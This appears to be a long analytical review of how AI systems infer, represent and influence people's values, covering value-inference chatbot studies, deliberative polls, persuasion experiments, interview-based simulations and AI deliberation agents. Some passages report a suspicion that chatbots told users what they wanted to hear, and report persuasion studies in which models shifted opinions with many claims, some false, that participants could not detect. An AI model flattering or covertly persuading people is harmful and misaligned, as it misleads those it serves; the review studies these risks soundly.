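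Chen and colleagues present only theory and simulations, so they don't show how strongly real people respond to these incentives. They reduce each preference to one number, give both people the same costs, and let each respond to the other's choice as if it were known. Their model lets people withhold information but not lie. If Alice and Bob disagreed and both representatives repeated what they heard, Alice could claim to be at 10 and move the decision from 5 to 6. A real system that averages positions would have to deal with people who exaggerate as well as people who withhold information.

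### A month of chats compared with a questionnaire

The study by Yun and colleagues is a useful test because its participants weren't trying to describe their values. The 20 participants exchanged messages with a chatbot called Day for an average of 24 days. They were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to talk like a good friend and no mention of values. Participants sent about 159 messages each, on subjects ranging from rodeos to burnout.

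Participants also completed a questionnaire by Schwartz, which covers 19 values with three items each. Each item describes what is important to someone, and participants rated how much this was like them from 1 to 6. A language model then answered the same 57 items on each participant's behalf, using only the chats.

The model gave the participant's exact answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two numbers picked at random would match 17% of the time and be within one point of each other 44% of the time. A program that gave everyone the most popular answer to each item might also beat chance. The correlation between the inferred and reported values was about 0.58, where 1 would mean that they came in the same order. Some of this probably reflects what people have in common, since most people care more about looking after their friends than about dominating others.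 The researchers asked participants to compare each profile with its opposite, but a comparison with another participant's profile would have shown better how much of it was personal.

When predicting how much people valued the freedom to develop their own ideas, the model was within one point 74.6% of the time, but its weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.01. Nearly everyone seems to have given similar answers, so the model could usually be close without distinguishing one person from another. Kappa was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), and below 0.1 for public image and the security of society.

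The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. Participants' answers to the three items on developing one's own ideas barely agreed with one another, and several people found during the interview that they had misread questions. The model was inconsistent on wealth. It treated wanting to be rich, wanting the power that money brings and wanting to show off expensive things as separate, while people who endorsed one tended to endorse the others.

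The model consistently overestimated how much participants valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that it inherited this tendency from its training data. The choice of topics could be another cause, because only 6.3% of the topics the software extracted from the chats concerned culture, compared with 23.4% for people and 22% for lifestyle. If participants seldom mentioned their traditions to Day, their silence may again have caused the low scores. Comparing the scores of participants who discussed their traditions with the scores of those who didn't would help to separate the two explanations.

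Participants mostly complained about how the model inferred values from their remarks. It cited one man's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. It rated a woman 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist. She rated herself 3 and said she didn't care what others thought. It inferred that another man wanted power over people because he had teased the chatbot. Others objected that the model had identified the right value but misjudged its strength, or that its assessment reflected only the part of their life they had chatted about.

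### Recognising oneself in an imitation

In a second test, participants rated four anonymous answers to each of five questions, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Everyone got the same two questions, including one about what the wealthy owe to society, and participants had written the other three themselves. For each question, a language model wrote one answer from the person's chats, one from their questionnaire scores, one from random values and one from what it took to be the opposite of the person's views. The table gives the average ratings.

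| Answer based on | Wealth | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants clearly preferred answers based on information about them. But answers based on a month of conversation did only slightly better than those based on 19 numbers from a questionnaire, and on wealth they did no better. The random answers scored in the middle of the scale, partly because participants found them pleasant and general enough to suit anyone. Participants also rated the opinion together with the way the model expressed it, so an answer could score well for its tone even if it got their view wrong.

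At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. This is consistent with the moderate match, because the question was about AI in general, not the accuracy of their own profile, and some participants may have agreed before the study began. When they compared their two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire answers.

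They read the model's reasons only after making that choice. The reasons included their own words and sounded plausible, and several participants then reinterpreted a question or revised their view of themselves. In some cases the model was probably right. One man admitted that his wish to be rich had shown in his chats, although he had told himself otherwise. In other cases, such as national security, someone may have abandoned a correct answer because of the explanation.

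The figure of 13 is therefore better evidence that the system was persuasive than that it was accurate. Yun and colleagues say they studied perceived alignment, and warn that fluent explanations may have raised acceptance. An experiment could test this by giving some participants a profile with several scores deliberately changed, along with an equally fluent explanation. If participants accepted the altered profiles as readily as others accepted unaltered ones, their approval would be weak evidence of what they value.

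The profiles could also change what people say. Of the 20 participants, 17 were worried about companies using this technology to create value profiles. In terms of Chen and colleagues' model, this worry raises the cost of disclosure. People who know that a chatbot is inferring their values may tell it less, or tell it what they want a company to believe.

### Counting only the values people state

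A more cautious method is to record a value only when someone states it. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this at Anthropic with 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025, all of which required subjective judgement from the company's chatbot, Claude. They mainly studied the values Claude expresses, which they inferred from its choices as well as its words, but for users they counted only explicit statements, to protect privacy. In their example, a user planning a family reunion is choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground, and wants everyone to come so that the reunion strengthens family bonds. The researchers would record "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", even though the user mentioned the difference in price.

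This rule prevents errors like the one about the kebab. It also prevents a system from treating silence as indifference, as long as the system records unmentioned values as unknown. Because the researchers published only totals over many conversations, nobody could use the results to build a profile of one person.

A rule that counts only stated values would discard most of the evidence. Huang and colleagues found no stated value in 54.9% of the conversations. The rule would also discard some good inferences. Yun and colleagues' model inferred from one participant's interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school that he cared about national stability. It gave that value the same score he did, but the rule would have left the score blank.

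An explicit statement need not reveal what someone cares about in life, either. The most common value among Claude's users was "authenticity", in 3.8% of conversations, followed by "efficiency" and "clarity". But authenticity came up most in tasks that involved writing marketing material, fiction and career documents. Someone who asks for an advertisement that sounds authentic has stated a requirement for the advertisement, and may not value authenticity anywhere else. Counting only explicit statements also doesn't correct for social pressure, since people are happy to state the values that make a good impression.

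For the woman in the wealth-tax discussion, the rule would record fairness and leave out prosperity, because her remark about the rich moving abroad is a prediction and doesn't name a value. She would look like a supporter of the tax. It is reasonable to infer that she also cares about prosperity, but she may be worried about something else, such as losing an employer. A dialogue system could mark fairness as stated, prosperity as inferred from her remark, and everything she has not discussed as unknown. It could then ask her about prosperity, and it would have no reason to give her a low score for values she has not discussed.

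## Whether the view held after discussion is the truer one

If the woman in the wealth-tax discussion changes her mind, the record will contain both opinions, and anyone who trains a model on it has to decide which to use. Many researchers would choose the later one, because she knew more when she formed it. But she may also have been outnumbered or talking to someone very persuasive.

### The case for considered views

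A considered view is one a person holds after learning about a question and discussing it. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue that most people never form considered views on most political issues. One opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything, so people have little reason to study policy. They also talk mainly to people who agree with them, and may never have heard a serious case for the other side.

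Some philosophers have made a similar argument about what is good for a person. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk because he doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to drink clear fluids instead. On such accounts, the woman's later view is better only if it is closer to the one she would hold with full information.

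David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned in the 1990s whether full information makes sense as a standard. Sobel pointed out that an informed self would have to know what different lives are like from the inside, and that some experiences are available only to people who don't know the alternatives. Growing up in a closed religious community, for instance, is probably different for someone who remembers living outside it. Rosati argued that a person who had absorbed so much information would be very unlike the original person, who might have no reason to adopt the informed self's wishes. Railton's version partly answers this objection because the informed self only advises the actual person and has to consider her circumstances, but the adviser's own outlook could still shape the advice.

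These objections matter less for a tax than for a choice between ways of life. A more practical difficulty is that no discussion provides full information, and learning part of the truth can move someone further from the view they would hold if they knew all of it. Suppose the woman learns that many millionaires left a country after it introduced a wealth tax, and she turns against the tax. If she had also learned that most left for other reasons, she might have returned to her earlier view.

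### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to estimate what the public would think under good conditions. The organisers survey a random sample, then give participants briefing materials that advisers with opposing views have checked, and assign them at random to small groups with neutral moderators. The groups discuss the arguments for and against each proposal and agree on questions for panels of competing experts. At the end, participants answer the original survey questions again in confidence. They never vote as a group or try to reach a consensus.

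America in One Room, a major deliberative poll, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same surveys but did not attend. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10, and Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 that most sharply divided Democrats from Republicans.

Some of the changes were large. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's answers barely changed. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it an average of 6.5 afterwards, partly because people at the end of a scale can move in only one direction.

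On four of the five divisive immigration proposals, both parties moved towards the side most Democrats already favoured, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. On a requirement for zero-emission vehicles, most of the change came from Democrats, whose average support fell from 6.9 to 6.1. On the Green New Deal, a plan for major public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap did not narrow. The ratings alone can't show whether the arguments for admitting refugees were better than many Republicans had realised or whether something about the event favoured that side.

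### Group polarization

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a reason to expect the opposite. Under what he calls the law of group polarization, discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, because members mostly hear arguments for that side and adjust their opinions to fit in with one another. If everyone in the woman's group disliked the tax, she might leave more firmly opposed to it without having heard a good argument that was new to her.

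Fishkin and colleagues reply that this describes ordinary conversation, and that deliberative polls remove both causes. Briefing materials and expert panels supply arguments for each side, and confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. People also reason more carefully when they expect to explain themselves and think their views will count. Over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

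This is a good defence of deliberative polls, but it doesn't extend to discussions without these safeguards. A review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found that about half reported an increase in polarization and half a decrease. Reduced polarization also isn't evidence that people are closer to the truth. If one party was right about a proposal before the discussion, a compromise would leave its members further from the right answer.

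### What remained a year later

A year later, participants' policy views and their feelings about the other party had mostly reverted, according to PolicyEd, an educational site of Stanford's Hoover Institution. The lasting effect was on political engagement. Participants who had started with little interest in politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to think their views worth hearing, to know which party controlled each house of Congress, and to vote. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, also reports significant differences from the control group in actual voting.

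The participants' return to their earlier opinions doesn't show that the views they held in Dallas were wrong. They went home to the same one-sided news and conversations that had shaped their original opinions, and the follow-up came during a presidential election campaign. They may have forgotten good arguments, or the weekend may have produced opinions that suited only that setting. Either way, a model trained on their ratings from the end of the weekend would have been a poor guide to what most of them thought a year later.

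### Movement and convergence in three online events

When opinions in a group become more similar, people may have persuaded one another, or everyone may simply have drifted towards the middle. Goyal and colleagues separate the two by checking whether people changed places. Suppose four people rate a wealth tax before a discussion, and consider two possible results:

| | Before | Everyone drifts | People change places |
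|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cara | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Both results contain the ratings 3, 4, 6 and 7, so they have the same average and the same spread. But in the first nobody has overtaken anyone else, while in the second Ann has gone from the strongest opponent to a supporter. The researchers measure this with a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / (all pairs)

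Four people make six pairs. In the first result, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, three keep their order and three swap, so τ is 0.

The researchers applied this to two deliberative polls run with Meta, each with a control group that only took the surveys. The 2022 poll, on the governance of virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants. Participants had a lower τ than the control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, so discussion almost always changed the order of opinions more than a repeated survey did.

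This effect is consistent but small. The typical τ in 2022 was 0.296 in the control group and 0.248 among participants, which means that about 65% of pairs kept their order without discussion and about 62% with it. Most of the reordering therefore occurs even without discussion. The extra reordering may come from reconsideration, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, but τ would also fall if the discussion had confused people and made their answers more random. A third survey some weeks later would help distinguish these explanations, since random changes would not persist.

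Opinions in the control groups became less spread out on nearly every question, just from taking the survey twice. Among people who took part in the discussions, opinions became more spread out on 39% of the questions in 2022 and on 9% in 2023. Without a control group, a researcher could easily have concluded that discussion caused a convergence that would have happened anyway.

### Who moved whom

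The third event was the American one from 2021 whose agenda included the wealth tax. It had no control group, but the researchers could link each group's transcript to its members' ratings. They scored each statement 0 for opposition, 1 for neutral and 2 for support, then averaged the scores for each group and proposal. When a group's average was half a point higher, its members' ratings of the proposal rose about 0.8 points more on the 0 to 10 scale.

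People who had changed their minds while reading the briefing materials may have just voiced their new opinions, in which case the discussion changed nothing. To check this, Goyal and colleagues looked only at members who said nothing about a proposal. These members' ratings also followed what others in their group had said, by about 0.6 points for the same half-point difference. This is fairly good evidence of influence, because the organisers had assigned people to groups at random, so the silent members had no obvious reason to share the speakers' reactions to the briefing unless the speakers had affected them. But something else the group had in common could still be responsible, and the researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

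Ratings followed the discussion more closely in groups whose members justified what they said. Whether members introduced new ideas made no clear difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. However, a statement scored highly for justification if it included "examples or anecdotes", whether or not these were true or typical, so a vivid story about one millionaire who moved to Monaco would count.

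The analysis also can't identify who persuaded whom, because it averages over all the speakers in a group. If the woman became more favourable to the tax, the transcript would show that her group had mostly praised it, but not which remark changed her mind. Researchers would need ratings from each person during the discussion, for example after every few turns. Frequent ratings could change the discussion, so some groups would have to go without them for comparison.

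### Using deliberative polls to judge chatbots

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use earlier deliberative polls as a standard for how language models should influence people. They took 65 proposals from four American polls, such as a wealth tax on the richest taxpayers, and recruited 4,088 people to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic. The rest talked about travel, to check whether merely using a chatbot changed people's opinions.

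About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average change for each proposal was positively related to the change in the original poll, both for the political questions and for those about chatbots. There was no such relationship for people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants enjoyed talking to some much more than others.

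The standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the original polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. The rise did not differ significantly from the change in the control group, so discussing the policies may not have caused it. But the conversations clearly didn't bring people together as the polls had. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models gave people the answers they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this.

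A match between averages is weak evidence of good influence. Suppose a deliberative poll raises average support for a wealth tax by half a point because people learn how it would work. A chatbot could produce the same increase by flattering supporters into being more enthusiastic, while its flattery of opponents had less effect. The averages would match, but nobody who talked to the chatbot would have learned anything.

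The standard is also open to dispute. Someone has to choose the experts and the contents of the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do so neutrally. They add that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, that all their data are American, and that old polls go out of date. A model could also do better than a poll and score worse for it, if it corrected a mistake in the briefing materials and so moved people in the opposite direction. The researchers therefore recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and advise against training models to match the polls. This seems right, because the comparison can reveal an odd influence but can't show that either the model or the poll brought people closer to the truth.

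### Whether people who share reasons also share preferences

Another approach is to ask whether people's preferences fit their reasons better after a discussion, whatever those preferences are. Niemeyer, Veri and Dryzek developed the Deliberative Reason Index for this in *How Deliberation Happens* (2023). Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, such as "people with more should contribute more", and rank several policies. The more two people agree about the considerations, the more similar their policy rankings should be.

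Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the index as

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average over all pairs of |agreement on considerations − agreement on preferences|)

where agreement is the correlation between two people's answers. Take the woman and the man in her group who thinks any tax on wealth is theft. Suppose both want to leave taxes alone, so their rankings correlate at 0.8, but their views of the considerations correlate at only 0.1. The difference is 0.7, which gives an index of −0.4. After the discussion, she decides that she would accept a tax that other countries also adopted, and the correlation between their rankings falls to 0.2. The difference is now only 0.1, so the index rises to 0.8. The two of them agree less than before, but each now has a preference that fits their reasons.

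*How Deliberation Happens* reports that the index rose in the vast majority of 19 deliberative forums. The rise depended on conditions, and it helped most when organisers first built up the group and its norms of discussion. In the 12 citizens' assemblies that Flechtner uses for comparison, with 407 participants in total, the average rise was 0.099. (His paper is mainly about groups of language models, whose simulated discussions raised the index much less.)

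The index assumes that the same considerations should lead to the same preferences, though it does not assume that people ought to agree or that any particular policy is correct. This assumption is not always true. Two people may both rate fairness and prosperity as very important but weigh them differently when they conflict. Their preferences would then differ for a good reason, but the difference would lower the group's index. The index would rise if a confident speaker convinced everyone of the same false claim about emigration and they all adjusted their preferences to fit. A higher index is therefore evidence that a group has connected its reasons to its preferences, but not that the reasons are sound.

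### Which changes of mind deliberation can explain

*Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) proposes a test for one person's choices. It applies when a discussion provides no new information but makes someone think harder about one kind of consequence, such as long-term ones. The person may then switch to another option only if it is strictly better in that respect. The test doesn't require the discussion to change any choice, and it doesn't assume that a change corrects a mistake.

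Suppose a city has money left over to spend on a tax rebate, road repairs or flood defences. The rebate brings the most benefit now and the least later, the flood defences do the reverse, and the road repairs are in between. A resident prefers the road repairs to the rebate and the rebate to the flood defences. After a discussion that stresses the long term, she could justifiably move the flood defences up her ranking, but not the rebate above the road repairs, because thinking harder about the long term is no reason to favour the rebate.

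The test can also detect problems that no single choice reveals. Suppose that after the discussion she chooses the flood defences over the roads, and the rebate over the flood defences. The test permits each choice on its own, since the first is a switch towards the long term and the second is no change. But she must still prefer the roads to the rebate, so her preferences form a cycle. Ertemel proves that a set of later choices passes the test exactly when combining them with the preferences that must stay the same creates no cycle. It also follows that if a series of discussions puts more and more stress on the long term, she can never return to an option she has abandoned when choosing from the same list.

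Ertemel's paper is purely theoretical, and it excludes most real deliberation. A deliberative poll gives people new facts, and someone who learns that flood defences don't work has a good reason to switch back to the rebate. The test suits a narrower case, such as a chatbot that reminds people of a consideration they already know about. A failure would mean that the chatbot did more than remind people or that one of the other assumptions was wrong, but the test can't distinguish between these. Passing would not show that the influence was fair, because a chatbot that pushed everyone to care only about the long term would pass easily.

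### When the other party is trying to persuade

All of these comparisons become harder to interpret if the interviewer or mediator is very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a language model about something unrelated to politics.

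Relative to the control group, ordinary people shifted other people's opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters shifted them by 8.3. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

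The models' persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A model limited to messages of human length and speed made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. This is a serious problem for anyone who prefers the later view because it is better informed. The woman may say that a conversation taught her a great deal about wealth taxes when much of what she heard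 was false.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Opinions also largely reverted after America in One Room, so fading doesn't show whether a change came from persuasion or from careful deliberation. If a consultation ends in a vote, even a temporary change could decide the result.

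These models were instructed to persuade, which an honest mediator would not be. Participants using the Habermas Machine tended to move towards the majority, but it writes one short statement at a time and doesn't argue with anyone. The experiments therefore show what such systems could do, not what they usually do. But the operator of a public consultation could secretly instruct an interviewer to persuade participants, and the transcripts might simply look informative.

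### What a record needs in order to reveal persuasion

The record must at least include a rating the person gave before reading any briefing or exchanging messages with the system, because without one a change of view can't be measured. It should also include everything the system wrote, the instructions it received and, for a mediator, the statements it considered but didn't show. A mediator that never writes anything false could still favour one side by leaving out certain statements.

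People's answers change even without discussion, so some participants should talk to the same system about an unrelated subject for comparison. Organisers could also assign people at random to mediators that use different models or instructions, much as random suggestions could test IRDA. Similar opinions across these groups would be less informative than different ones, since all the mediators might lean the same way. Organisers could include a mediator with a deliberate, known lean to check whether the test can detect an influence of that size, but they should tell participants about it afterwards.

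To distinguish participants who learned something from those who were misled, researchers could check the system's factual claims, tell participants which ones were false, and ask for their ratings again. If the woman turned against the tax because of an invented figure about emigration, the correction should make her more favourable to it, but it should make little difference if her reason didn't depend on the figure.

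## Whether a model built from someone's words can answer for them on new questions

The woman in the wealth-tax discussion spent an hour on that one tax. A model that could answer for her only on that tax would be of little use, because she could just as easily vote on it herself. People want software to represent them in decisions they have no time for, such as next month's vote on parking charges, but her discussion contains nothing about parking.

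On all four views, a model has to go beyond what a person has already expressed. An agreement model has to predict how she would rate statements not yet written. A digital representative has to reach the result she would have reached in meetings she doesn't attend. If she reached her view of a tax through reflection, a system has to apply that view to cases she never considered. The fourth view makes the boldest claim, that the values she expressed on one subject show what she would want on another.

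Most experiments have made answering for someone easier than it would be in practice. Jarrett and colleagues' representatives, for example, could read the person's opinion on the question under discussion. Fell's agents did answer new questions, but for only 12 people and with mixed results.

### How much a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewed each of them for about two hours. The AI followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, covering the person's life story and their views on subjects such as race and policing, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic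 games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to answer as that person would. The 2024 version of the paper used GPT-4o. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, leaves out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, and adds several comparisons. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between predicting the most common answer and retest agreement each method closed.

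| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Share of retest agreement | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Conventional model (decision trees) | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
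| Language model fine-tuned on both | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A simulation based on an interview is right 87% as often as the person's own earlier answers (69.4 / 79.5). That sounds close to a copy of the person. But someone who knew nothing about her, and always gave the commonest answer, would already reach 75% (59.3 / 79.5). The interview therefore closes half of the remaining gap:

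(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 10.1 / 20.2 = 50%

If we assume that the woman is typical, we predict her answers to about 59 of 100 questions correctly. Two hours of conversation add another ten, while demographics add only one. The gain from conversation is still much smaller than one would expect from the percentages of retest agreement.

The same correction applies to the often-quoted figure of 85%, which comes from the 2024 version. The simulations gave the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The 85% is the first number divided by the second, not the share of answers the simulations got right. On this scale, random guessing, which was right 27% of the time, would have scored 33%, and simulations based on demographics scored 71%.

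Retest agreement isn't strictly a ceiling, either. If people have fixed views but sometimes misreport them, an accurate model of those views could predict their answers better than their own earlier answers do. The simulations may therefore be further from the best possible result than the table suggests.

The comparison is unfair to the simulations in one way, because finding the most common answer or training decision trees requires other people's answers to the same question. A language model with an interview transcript doesn't need those answers, so it could attempt a question nobody had ever asked, such as one about parking charges. But the General Social Survey has been running since 1972 and publishes its results, so the model had probably learned how Americans tend to answer it. Although the survey questions weren't in the transcript, the model's accuracy could well be lower on questions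 that are also missing from its training data.

### What the model gets from the interview

According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half or so, the model presumably has to rely on what similar people tend to think.

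Interviews predicted answers about background, work, religion, class and well-being better than survey answers did. Survey answers were better at predicting attitudes, which are mostly what a representative needs to know. To predict the woman's views on ten future proposals, a council might learn more by asking her to rate a few dozen old ones than by asking about her life, and it would take less of her time.

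The details of the conversation seem to matter little. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they instead replaced the transcript with bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy was 68.7%. A shorter interview might therefore do nearly as well, though random excerpts from two hours cover more subjects than a 24-minute conversation would.

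The richer record makes the simulation more personal. Among 200 participants, simulations based on demographics agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, 75% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

The simulations still made people's attitudes more predictable from their politics than they really were. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.38 in simulations based on interviews and survey answers, and 0.57 in those based on demographics. Such a model would tend to make someone like the woman, whose opinions are politically mixed, seem more ideologically consistent than she is.

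The economic games gave the most discouraging result. In one of them, participants decided how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews were off by 0.28, the same as always guessing the average choice. Simulations based on demographics were off by 0.27, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Interviewing someone about their life for two hours therefore didn't help predict how much they would share. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when something is at stake. If so, a representative might answer the woman's next survey well and still misjudge what she would give up for fairness.

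Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds equity in it. They had designed the study and collected the data before then. The current version of the paper is more cautious than the first and concludes that the findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

### An agent that takes part from memory

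Low and colleagues run Habermolt, a website where AI agents deliberate for people who aren't there. By May 2026, it had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

An agent starts by chatting with its user and saving what it learns in a text document, which it consults in every later discussion. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It then writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The website combines the agents' rankings using the Schulze method. All of this can happen without the user's knowledge. The user can also send the agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.

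Low and colleagues used this difference to examine what agents do on questions their users haven't discussed with them. Within each discussion, opinions written from memory had an average cosine similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of language models, produced opinions that were just as alike (0.747).

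Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions. The correlation between the length of an agent's memory and its opinion's similarity to the others was 0.15. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own default view fills in whatever the memory doesn't cover. More general information about a person would then do little to help an agent represent her views on parking if the memory contains nothing on that topic.

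This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, compared with 766 from memory. Users who ask for an interview on a subject may also have more unusual views about it. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe showed that similarity reflects wording as well as position, so agents with different views could score highly just by writing in the same style. A better test would have an agent write one opinion from memory and another after interviewing the user on the topic, then ask her which is closer to her own.

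### Vague statements and missing corrections

If an agent has little information about its user's views on a subject, it can safely endorse only general statements. Low and colleagues found a related trade-off between how well a group statement represented the agents' users and how easily a policymaker could act on it. They compared ten ways of producing such statements in ten discussions, and two language models rated each statement on both measures. For ease of action, a score of 1 meant a pure principle, such as "we must prioritise ethical AI", and a score of 4 meant that the statement named who must do what, with a binding condition such as a deadline.

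Habermolt's own method produced the most representative statements, but the two judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 for specificity. When a language model was simply asked for the most specific position that the majority supported, its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that agents do not recognise these specific statements as their own, but the judges disagreed when they compared the specific statement with a standard one from each agent's point of view. One judge preferred the specific statement in 26% of clear verdicts and the other in 87%, close to its 93% for Habermolt's own method. The specific statements may therefore represent the agents much less well or only slightly less well, and nobody asked the users for their own verdicts.

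Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. A correction changes only the agent's future actions, so opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they were. The more discussions an agent joins, the more of these opinions its user would have to find and fix by hand.

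The few corrections show what agents tend to get wrong. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a second consideration where the agent had committed them to one side. One complained that they couldn't understand what the agent had written. The agents are instructed not to use phrases such as "however" or present both sides, which may partly explain these errors. The woman's remark, "Fair, but it would drive the rich abroad", breaks both rules. Her agent would have to pick one half of it or report that she had no clear position, and neither would represent her.

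### What a model carries over from past choices

Suppose the woman has chosen between five pairs of proposals, and each time she picked the fairer one, which was also the shorter one. In the next pair, one proposal is fair but long and the other is short but unfair. She will pick the first if fairness guided her earlier choices, and the second if she just dislikes reading.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on thousands of problems with this structure. Each problem paired two values with two surface features. In one example, a user choosing legal software always preferred a tool that avoided harm and adapted to its users over one that corrected past errors and always worked the same way. The model saw 5, 20 or 40 such choices. The researchers then swapped the features, so that the tool that avoided harm now always worked the same way, and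 asked the model which tool the user would choose.

Across nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time and the surface feature the rest of the time. Every model was below 50%. Showing the models 40 choices instead of five made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same companies. The rate was above 50% for tradition but well below average for some other values, such as fidelity.

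These figures measure which assumption the models make about what people usually care about, so they are not error rates. The examples fit both explanations perfectly and don't show which prediction is right, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, so any answer depends on such an assumption. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always reasonable. They also didn't have people attempt the same task. In one check, participants who knew which value a user preferred expected the user to follow it in 91% of cases, but they didn't have to infer it from a list of choices, and the features hadn't been swapped.

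A second experiment is more worrying because it did have a right answer. When the researchers told the models to go by the underlying value, the rate rose only to 33%. Having the models reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often focused on surface features. Yet the models were accurate when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. They seem to have had more trouble recognising a value in a list of choices than applying a named one.

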